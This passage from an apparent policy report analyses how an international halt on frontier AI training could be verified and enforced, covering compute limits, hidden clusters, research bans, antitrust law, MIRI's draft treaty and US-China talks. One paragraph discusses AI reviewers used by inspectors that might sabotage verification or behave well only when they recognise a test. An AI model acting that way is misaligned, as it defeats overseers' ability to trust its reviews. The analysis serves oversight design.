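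That figure is for running models, so it does not belong in the table, where r describes training. It matters more for AI systems that do research. If the gain continued at that rate, the same hidden chips could do about three times as much of that work each year as the year before. Cheaper hardware would also let a cheater buy more chips, but a register that tracked every new chip should reveal the purchases.

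### Small experiments and large gains

In an earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett estimated how much computing researchers need to discover better methods. He cataloged 36 innovations used in two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the original papers to estimate the compute needed to develop each one. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more total operations than were used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

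The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop, which one H100 could perform in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, because they were mostly more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. MIRI's draft would not require an owner to register sixteen H100s, which could perform about 10^21 FLOP, roughly GPT-2's total, in under two days.

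The true compute requirements were probably higher. Barnett could count only the experiments in published papers, which leave out failed attempts and often the later tests at larger scale. Requirements are also rising. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, so a cap could slow future research more than it would have slowed past research. But researchers who were short of chips would learn to use less compute.

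Barnett's count also gives every innovation equal weight. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute individual innovations save. They removed modern features from a small transformer and compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. On small models, all the innovations they tested saved less than tenfold combined. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolated to a 2023 training budget of about 10^22 FLOP, the saving is 352-fold.

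A second change, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data, saves another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360-fold. Measured in logarithms, because the gains multiply, the two changes account for

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 88% of it.

Barnett concludes that compute limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but Gundlach and colleagues think such limits might slow it substantially, because developers need large training runs both to benefit from the best methods and to recognize them. The transformer shows how both can be right. Its inventors tested it on one machine with eight chips, but its largest benefits appeared in training runs hundreds of times bigger.

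Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that reduces the compute needed twofold at 10^15 FLOP and a thousandfold at 10^25 FLOP. Researchers would have to test it at many scales to learn how the savings grow. A secret laboratory with a few chips could therefore collect promising ideas during a halt, but it would struggle to tell which ones were valuable until it could use a large cluster.

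The evidence for this is still thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and did not test reinforcement learning or better data. Ho points out that they extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude, and suspects that data drove much of the progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, though, r would fall during a halt even without research restrictions, because part of the measured progress came from ever larger training runs.

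### Training spread over many small sites

A cheater might also spread one large training run over many unregistered clusters linked by the internet. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Ansari thinks frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if the technique keeps improving.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a rule to the draft agreement to make such training harder to hide. Owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. Together with a search for existing chips, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, the rule should make such an operation "highly unlikely"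 to stay secret.

The full study is more cautious. According to MIRI's summary of Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a network of unregistered sites could exceed every existing or proposed threshold, and hardware costing less than $4 billion would be enough for 10^26 FLOP. That price would put off most companies, but a government could afford it. Rahman therefore recommends forensic accounting and chip tracking as well as the limits on clusters.

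Electricity records could help find the sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, so they would stand out on a residential meter. They would also stand out on a commercial meter of their own, because they run day and night. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had such a steady profile. Utilities have found loads of this size before. At the peak, about 4,000 cannabis farms in British Columbia were stealing electricity. BC Hydro compared readings from different points on the grid and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

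A cluster on the same meter as a much larger business would be harder to notice, and inspectors would have to visit in person. Parshall estimates that 235,000 sites in the United States use enough electricity to mask 16 chips. If k of N possible sites contain hidden chips and inspectors visit n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

A run of 10^26 FLOP within two years would need about 130 sites, and roughly 2,650 inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 sites, so the same chance of detection would require about 24,000 inspections a year. A run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need only two sites and, by the same formula, about 91,000 inspections a year. For comparison, the U.S. workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

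Random inspections therefore work best for agreements with high limits and become less useful as better algorithms force the limit down. Parshall also assumes that inspectors recognize every hidden cluster they visit and that the electricity records are honest. A private company could not easily falsify those records, but a government running the project itself might.

### Checking on researchers

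In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check that nobody is breaking a ban on research, but leaves open which research the ban should cover. He lists 28 mechanisms, grouped by what they target. Five, including all three in the last row below, are preventive measures that do not verify anything in the usual sense.

| Target | Mechanisms |
| --- | --- |
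| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers, intelligence on known targets, searches for unknown ones, interviews, warrants and inspections, orders from leaders to comply, lie detection, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organizations (12) | AI code review, resident auditors, monitoring of employees' devices, checks on chip design and on chip fabrication, signed statements by staff, review of research plans, review before publication, training for researchers, record-keeping, model tests, controlled workplaces |
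| Declared chips (5) | Review of training methods, of training data and of what models are asked to do, detection of forbidden experiments, approved models only |
| Spread of dangerous resources (3) | Preventing research-capable models, stopping their spread, protecting algorithms and data |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be most effective at finding covert projects. He models rewards on those of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government project would pay no penalty, so the members of a moratorium would have to fund the reward themselves. They could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

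Interviews are practical because few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands. Fifty interviewers could interview 30,000 researchers once a year if each did three interviews a day for 200 days. Officials from a researcher's own country might supervise the interview to prevent abuse, but their presence could discourage honest answers.

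Searches could uncover written evidence, since researchers usually record their ideas and results. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right to demand short-notice inspections, which the host may not refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

Known AI companies would be easier to watch. Resident auditors could follow their daily work, as embedded evaluators have begun to do. Unlike those evaluators, the auditors would answer to the verification authority and look specifically for banned research. An AI system could screen all code, experiment logs and documents, and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not see trade secrets. Companies could also register their research plans in advance. Registration would prevent accidental violations and make it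 hard to pass off an unregistered project as a misunderstanding, though it would not stop a determined cheater.

Reviewing the training code run on monitored chips may be the most valuable check. A covert group might develop a new method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to make full use of the method, and inspectors would probably be monitoring nearly all large clusters. If inspectors allowed only methods that were already known or irrelevant to frontier AI, the group could not use its new method on those clusters. The check would be especially effective if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains appear only at scale.

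Inspectors could also require classifiers that check users' prompts and models' answers for signs of forbidden research. Many companies already screen for other dangerous uses, so Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to outsiders that the screening covers every chip would be much harder. A stricter rule would let chips run only approved models, but the closest precedent, copy protection for media and software, has a poor record.

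The last group of measures would keep AI that can do research from being built or spreading. For example, an agreement might limit programming code to 5% of a new model's training data and cap its score on tests of AI research. These limits come too late for existing models, since Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code in May. Preventing the theft or release of such models is now more urgent, but Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced state. Algorithms are even harder to protect, because the secret may be small enough for an employee to remember.

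### What a ban might achieve

Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments would enforce the ban.

A rough calculation shows what this would mean for a compute limit. Suppose that r would otherwise be 10. Research usually has diminishing returns, so losing nine-tenths of the effort should cost less than nine-tenths of the progress. Gan's model assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it. If the same rule applied to effort in general, a cut to 10% would leave √0.1 ≈ 32% of the former pace, and r would be

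10^0.32 ≈ 2.1.

A cut to 1% would slow the pace to a tenth, and r would be about 1.26. MIRI's allowance of 16 unregistered chips would then take between 4 and 12 years to shrink to one, instead of 14 months. Parshall reports that Rahman assumes efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under a MIRI-style halt, in which case the allowance would take almost seven years to shrink to one.

These figures come from applying one guess to another, so they could easily be wrong by several years. But they suggest that a ban on research could be useful even if some people broke it.

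### When AI systems do the research

A secret project currently needs both experts and chips. Investigators can notice when experts leave their universities, question their relatives and offer them asylum. Once AI systems can do the research, a project will need only chips, and these methods will not work on software that an operator can copy like any other file. Scher considers undiscovered data centers the most difficult challenge for verifiers.

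Such a system would not need much hardware. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster too small to need registration under MIRI's draft could hold one of these models. Barnett therefore thinks preventing the training of dangerous models would be far less costly than controlling their use afterwards. Verifying that a developer has deleted every copy of a model is an unsolved problem.

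Automation helps verifiers in one way, because monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. Inspectors could require a company to record everything its AI agents write and every program they run. Few human researchers would tolerate being recorded this way. At a declared site, these records could be more complete than what inspectors would learn from interviews.

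It is unclear how much automated researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips. Ho leans toward thinking a shortage of compute would hold them back, but gives about a 15% chance that efficiency would improve by five orders of magnitude in a year once AI automates research. Work that now takes 10^24 FLOP would then take 10^19, which one H100 could perform in about seven hours, and no limit on chips would work. In a July report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell suggests that the difficulty of dividing work among millions of virtual researchers and combining the results could also slow progress.

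*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers measures such as slower connections between chips and frequent memory wipes. It finds no fundamental reason why these would slow research if an agreement began when AI could already create new algorithms quickly. They might, but verifiers could not count on it. Relying on them would be safer if governments introduced them earlier.

People could not read everything that thousands of AI agents wrote, so inspectors would probably need AI reviewers as well. Scher worries that a reviewer could be tricked into approving forbidden work, might not be skilled enough, or might try to sabotage the verification. Inspectors would also need proof that the review took place every time. They could test a reviewer's skill by planting known violations in the code. Sabotage would be harder to rule out, because a model that recognized the test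 might behave well only during it. Each government could supply its own reviewer, and human experts could examine cases where the reviewers disagreed, but two models trained on similar data might miss the same violation.

### The cost to open science

Computer scientists often share their code as they develop it. Under the strictest of Scher's mechanisms, researchers in controlled fields would need permission to publish, could no longer develop their code in public, and would have monitoring software on their work devices. American law already allows some restrictions of this kind. It classifies information about nuclear weapons design by default, and a 1951 law lets the government block the publication of patent applications that affect national security. However, more scientists and businesses use AI than ever needed to know how to design a bomb.

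Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible and to leave safe, specialized AI alone. That line would be hard to draw because many methods that make training more efficient also make permitted services cheaper to run, and Scher acknowledges that nobody can easily predict where a line of research will lead. The restrictions would cover thousands of people if they applied only to technical staff at frontier companies, but tens of millions if they applied to all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies.

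Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. The danger varies greatly by mechanism. Whistleblower channels are minimally invasive and need no new technology, so governments could set them up first. Reviewing the training code on large clusters would affect relatively few people. Reviewing papers before publication would affect many more, and it would do little to stop a covert government project, whose members would not submit papers.

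The burden of research restrictions would also grow with the length of the halt. Barnett estimates that a pause of a few months might need no research restrictions, while a halt of several years would need them throughout. Negotiators could give each restriction an expiry date and renew it only if there was evidence that the compute limit still depended on it. Some of that evidence would have to come from research on algorithmic progress, so the agreement would need to allow enough of that research to produce it.

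## Whether violations could be punished

Detection deters violations only if a penalty is likely to follow. A government can fine or close a company that breaks an agreement to halt, but American law may forbid companies from making such an agreement. An agreement between states would avoid that problem, but no court or police force can make a great power keep it.

### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main U.S. law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, normally including agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a coordinated pause has this form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

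Even if a court did weigh benefits against harm, it might not count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI more leniently, since its worst risks would fall largely on people who have no dealings with the companies. But finding out could take years of litigation and risk triple damages and class actions.

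The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other developers pause similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement is the riskiest version. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and call the pauses. This would be easier to defend than a formal agreement, though one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

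Verification makes the legal position worse, because inspection rights, duties to notify and penalties for defecting are good evidence that an agreement exists. The unilateral stop that Häggström favors carries much less legal risk. Courts also generally refuse to uphold illegal contracts, so if OpenAI broke an unlawful agreement, Anthropic probably could not sue.

The government could reduce the antitrust risks of a pause in several ways, some much more reliable than others. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. New guidance could explain when the agencies would weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it automatically. That would make a case by either agency less likely, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

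Companies that turned the voluntary White House accord into a joint pause would still be exposed to antitrust liability, even if the White House had informally encouraged them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known of their scheme and gone along with it.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may offer a better route. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and companies that follow an agreement can cite it as a defense in an antitrust suit. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in 2020 so medical suppliers could cooperate during the pandemic. An administration would have to find that slowing AI serves national defense, and the current one mostly argues the opposite.

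Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at defined levels of capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A binding order from an agency could have much the same effect if Congress had authorized the agency to issue it. Either would also let the government punish a company that did not stop. An antitrust exemption would only permit companies to agree to stop, and Felstead wants any exemption to be narrow so that companies cannot use it to hide ordinary collusion.

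### What a company would risk today

No U.S. law sets a general limit on the size of a training run, so a company that broke a voluntary pause would mainly risk penalties for misleading people about it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can act against those that deceive investors.

California's SB 53 comes closest to making a pause enforceable. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow that framework. A company could write a promise to pause into its framework and so give California the power to punish a breach. However, the company could later amend the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons. The maximum penalty per violation is only about a millionth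 of Anthropic's valuation at the time of the June report.

The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, but the EU's rules cover transparency and risk management and do not ban large training runs.

By comparison, the Sherman Act allows fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison sentences of up to 10 years for individuals. American law could therefore punish companies more heavily for agreeing to pause than for breaking the agreement.

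### How MIRI's draft would respond

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts with a request for an explanation and allows military force as a last resort.

| Response | Who can decide on it | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask a member to explain a suspected violation | Any member | Acknowledgment in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days |
| Inspect a suspected site | Executive Council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours |
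| Find a violation, then require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions | Executive Council, by consensus | None |
| Impose trade restrictions, asset restrictions or visa bans | Any member | None |
| Sabotage, seize or destroy the chips and facilities ("Protective Actions") | Any member with credible evidence | Must stop once the threat has ended |

The deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but inspectors could still arrive too late. If a country took all five days to reply and the council then agreed at once to an inspection, inspectors would enter on the sixth day. By then, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could have completed two training runs at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A site with 1,000 would need 29 days for one run, so inspectors would probably arrive in time. During the 24 hours before access, officials could watch the site and search anyone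 leaving it. This should keep the chips in place, but the operator could still erase the chips' memory.

A bigger problem is that the draft has the council's first two members, the United States and China, decide by consensus. Either could apparently block the milder responses to a suspected violation, such as an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had cheated. But each could still impose sanctions or take Protective Actions, the most dangerous response, without the other's consent.

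Members would promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate against it. The council would review each action afterwards, but a council member that had carried one out could presumably veto any criticism. Scher and colleagues justify early action by the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article covers self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training a model is an attack.

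A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable all its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving. A country that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would have little reason to give up or disable the equipment.

### Threatening a nuclear-armed power

Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents for Protective Actions. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. They also cite North Korea, which withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. North Korea received sanctions, which they acknowledge did not stop it.

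A rough calculation shows why a threat against a nuclear power might be hard to believe. Let d be the chance that the forbidden project would cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened, s the chance that an attack would stop it, and q the chance that the attack would start a nuclear war. If the attacker considers the two disasters equally bad, and ignores all other costs, attacking makes sense only when

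s × d > q.

A government that sees a 10% chance of AI catastrophe, and expects an attack to prevent it half the time, would attack only if the risk of nuclear war were below 5%. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, the risk of war would have to be below 0.05%. A government that doubts AI is very dangerous therefore cannot convincingly threaten an attack, and a violator would know this from the government's public statements.

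Failing to punish detected violations weakens deterrence even when verification works well. In the calculation from the first section, p must be the chance that a violation is both detected and punished. If inspectors detect 90% of violations and governments punish 30% of those, p is 27%, which is below even the 32% needed in Gan's example.

Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to act, and that stating the threat openly makes it clearer. That may be true of leaders who share MIRI's view of the risk. Even then, retaliation would be no less likely, especially if the country under attack believed its project was safe or the accusation was false.

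Threats of smaller penalties are more credible. One option in the draft's notes is for the two powers to install kill switches in each other's registered clusters, so that either could permanently disable the other's chips without a missile strike. Another is to put important data centers in third countries, which could seize them. A kill switch would not disable a hidden cluster, but losing every registered chip would be a severe punishment for running one. However, each government would be giving its rival, and any hacker who found a flaw, the power to shut down a large part of its economy.

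Withholding chips is less drastic, but the United States has already used much of that leverage. It limits China to the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, and even those sales need a license. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as seeing a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tries to build its own chips. Threatening to stop those sales would therefore achieve little. Offering to relax existing controls in return for inspections might work better, because China would then lose the access it had gained if it violated the halt.

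### What earlier agreements show

The Soviet biological weapons program shows how a ban without inspections can fail. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret program, partly through a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. Other members had no right to inspect Soviet facilities. They could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Even then, the United States and Britain first raised it with Moscow privately, and Russia admitted to the program only in 1992.

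The program employed tens of thousands of people, so a large staff does not guarantee a leak. If only 1,000 of them understood its purpose, and none told a foreign government about it in the 14 years between the treaty's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection, then each person's chance of telling one was probably below about 0.02% a year. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 people would have about a 10% chance of being exposed each year. At the 1% rate used earlier, the chance would be over 99%. AI researchers today can travel and communicate much more freely than Soviet scientists could, but a government could restrict the few it chose for a secret project. A large AI cluster also needs far more electricity than a biological laboratory, which gives investigators another way to find it.

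A moratorium can also end openly, as the halt to nuclear testing did in 1961. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in late 1958, without agreeing on inspections, while they negotiated a treaty. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced it would start again. It tested a bomb two days later and exploded more than 50 within about two months.

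The Soviet nuclear tests that broke the testing moratorium in 1961 were easy to detect, but the Soviet Union had prepared for them in secret. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but took almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. President Kennedy concluded that the country should never again offer a moratorium without inspections. An AI developer could also prepare in secret, by storing chips, training data and better algorithms, and its first training run would be much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

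Inspectors can miss a program if they look only where the host tells them to, as happened in Iraq. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material, while Iraq secretly worked on a bomb, partly at the same complex the inspectors visited. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found the program. One of its methods used large electromagnets to enrich uranium, a technique most experts considered obsolete. Secret AI developers might likewise choose a method verifiers had not thought to look for.

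In 1997, six years after the Gulf War, the IAEA approved a stronger model agreement. It gives inspectors access to more places and lets them look for undeclared material, but each country has to accept it separately. Iraq had accepted the tougher inspections of the 1990s only after losing the war, and its obstruction still led to the 1998 bombing. Under an AI halt, the United States and China would have to admit inspectors voluntarily. Forbidden training also leaves nothing like the uranium particles that can reveal nuclear work after the equipment has been removed.

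The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the best evidence that two hostile nuclear powers can accept intrusive inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating in 1981, signed in 1987, and destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. Each could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. MIRI's draft sets the same annual quota for challenge inspections.

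Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty could visit only agreed sites. The United States had wanted the right to search almost anywhere, but dropped the idea in 1987 because it did not want Soviet inspectors searching sensitive American sites. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. American officials believed the tests had begun in about 2008. After five years of fruitless argument, and about 11 years after the first suspected tests, the United States left the treaty, which was its main remedy.

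The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member countries request a challenge inspection of almost any site. The treaty's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours. Yet no country has requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997, even against Syria, which joined in 2013 and later used chemical weapons.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may have avoided requesting inspections because they feared a counter-request, or an inspection that found nothing and made the suspect look innocent. They used other investigations instead. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN-backed inquiry that had blamed Syria for attacks. The Convention's own organization then set up a team to identify those responsible, and members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after it joined. An AI inspection could not wait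 that long. The Convention also lets a host keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which is enough time for 10,000 H100s to complete a training run at MIRI's limit. An AI agreement would probably need frequent, routine visits, so that requesting one did not amount to a public accusation.

### Who would judge disputed evidence

Governments that start with different suspicions can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose an alarm goes off in 90% of cases when a country is cheating and 10% when it isn't. The odds of cheating then change as follows:

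new odds = old odds × (90% / 10%).

After one alarm, a government that had put the chance of cheating at 5% would raise its estimate to 32%, while one that had started at 50% would raise it to 90%. A second, independent alarm of the same quality would bring the first government to 81%. A neutral body could not make the two governments agree on the chance of cheating after one alarm, but it could help them agree on how often such alarms are false and what further evidence to collect.

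Under MIRI's draft, the Technical Body would gather the evidence and the Executive Council would decide what it meant. This makes sense for disputes about smaller members, but not when one of the two countries on the council is accused. A simple change would let either country order an inspection, which could be cancelled only if both agreed. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a roughly similar rule. Scher and colleagues would then have to persuade both governments to give up a veto that protects their most secret sites.

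Negotiators could also make some consequences automatic. For example, if a country refused access for 24 hours, the other could be allowed to match a specified amount of its computing until access resumed. A technical panel would only need to establish that inspectors had been kept out, which is much easier to judge than whether a recording of electric current shows training. The panel should include experts from both countries and publish how confident it is in its findings.

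Iraq shows that a false accusation can be at least as damaging as a missed violation. By early 2003, UN inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, and they wanted more time. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had hidden so much in the past that its denials carried little weight. Neutral inspectors cannot force a powerful government to wait for their findings.

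### What would start and end a moratorium

A moratorium could start on an agreed date or when a particular event occurs. MIRI wants a halt as soon as governments will accept one, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a halt would begin only when a model failed a test. That would disrupt useful work less, but the model would already exist and its developer would have a reason to dispute the result. METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much room there could be for argument. The parties could avoid some disputes by having one outside team run all the tests and by treating an unclear result as a failure.

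They also need to agree on what would end the halt. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, work would resume once the model met defined safety thresholds. Scher and colleagues suggest much more demanding conditions, which could take decades to meet. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in making AI pursue intended goals. Experts would need to agree on methods for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to continue development. Leaders could also require solutions to unemployment and concentrated power.

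Most of these conditions call for judgment, and reasonable people could disagree for years about whether experts had reached a consensus or whether a project was cautious enough. The rule for what happens while they disagree may therefore matter more than the conditions themselves. MIRI's draft has no expiry date, and council members have to agree on any amendment, so the more cautious of the two powers could keep the limits in force. If the agreement instead lapsed every two years unless both powers renewed it, the less cautious one could end it by not renewing it.

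A permanent agreement is safer if both sides stay in it, but an impatient government might prefer to leave or cheat. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may eventually have to weigh the risk that someone is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. The draft schedules a review every three years, which would at least give leaders a chance to loosen the rules before they faced that choice.

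Ending the halt abruptly would reward whoever had prepared best, as the Soviet Union had when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. The parties could instead raise the compute limit in steps, perhaps threefold at a time, and check the models trained at each step before the next. Moving from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would take about six steps. Verification would have to continue throughout, because a developer that exceeded the current limit during this period could gain almost as much as one that had cheated during the halt.

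### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have agreed to no limits on development and no inspections. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments did establish a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

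Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said that the channel would let the two sides alert each other to serious incidents. In the same speech, which *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers, he also mentioned plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. MIRI lists such hotlines among the measures governments could take immediately. A hotline could help a country explain a runaway AI system before its rival mistook it for an attack. The two governments could also use it to ask about suspicious data centers, though neither has announced a duty to answer.

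On November 19, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. MIRI's gradual path begins with modest promises of this sort, but this one tests trust more than verification, because an outsider can almost never see whether a person approved a particular strike. Trump said the next day that the two countries would "do some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's account of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

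China has published increasingly serious warnings about AI. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a government safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals people don't expect and threaten human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. However, the article did not call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs adds that some readers may see it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are openly pursuing AI self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

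The American government has been more explicit in resisting a slowdown. In September, the day after announcing the dialogue, Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to "hoaxes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also argued that a country in the lead should not open its technology to a rival. That objection applies to inspections as well as joint research, because inspectors would learn something about American facilities. Congress was divided and inactive, and Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

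Washington is also tightening its export controls while it talks with China. On the day *Qiushi* published its warning, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. After the summit, AsiaOne reports, Bessent argued that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while holding firm on export controls. That could work for sharing information about accidents. It would be harder in a moratorium, because each side would have to show the other where its chips are, and China might suspect that Washington would use that information to enforce its export controls.

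Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariffs to settle.
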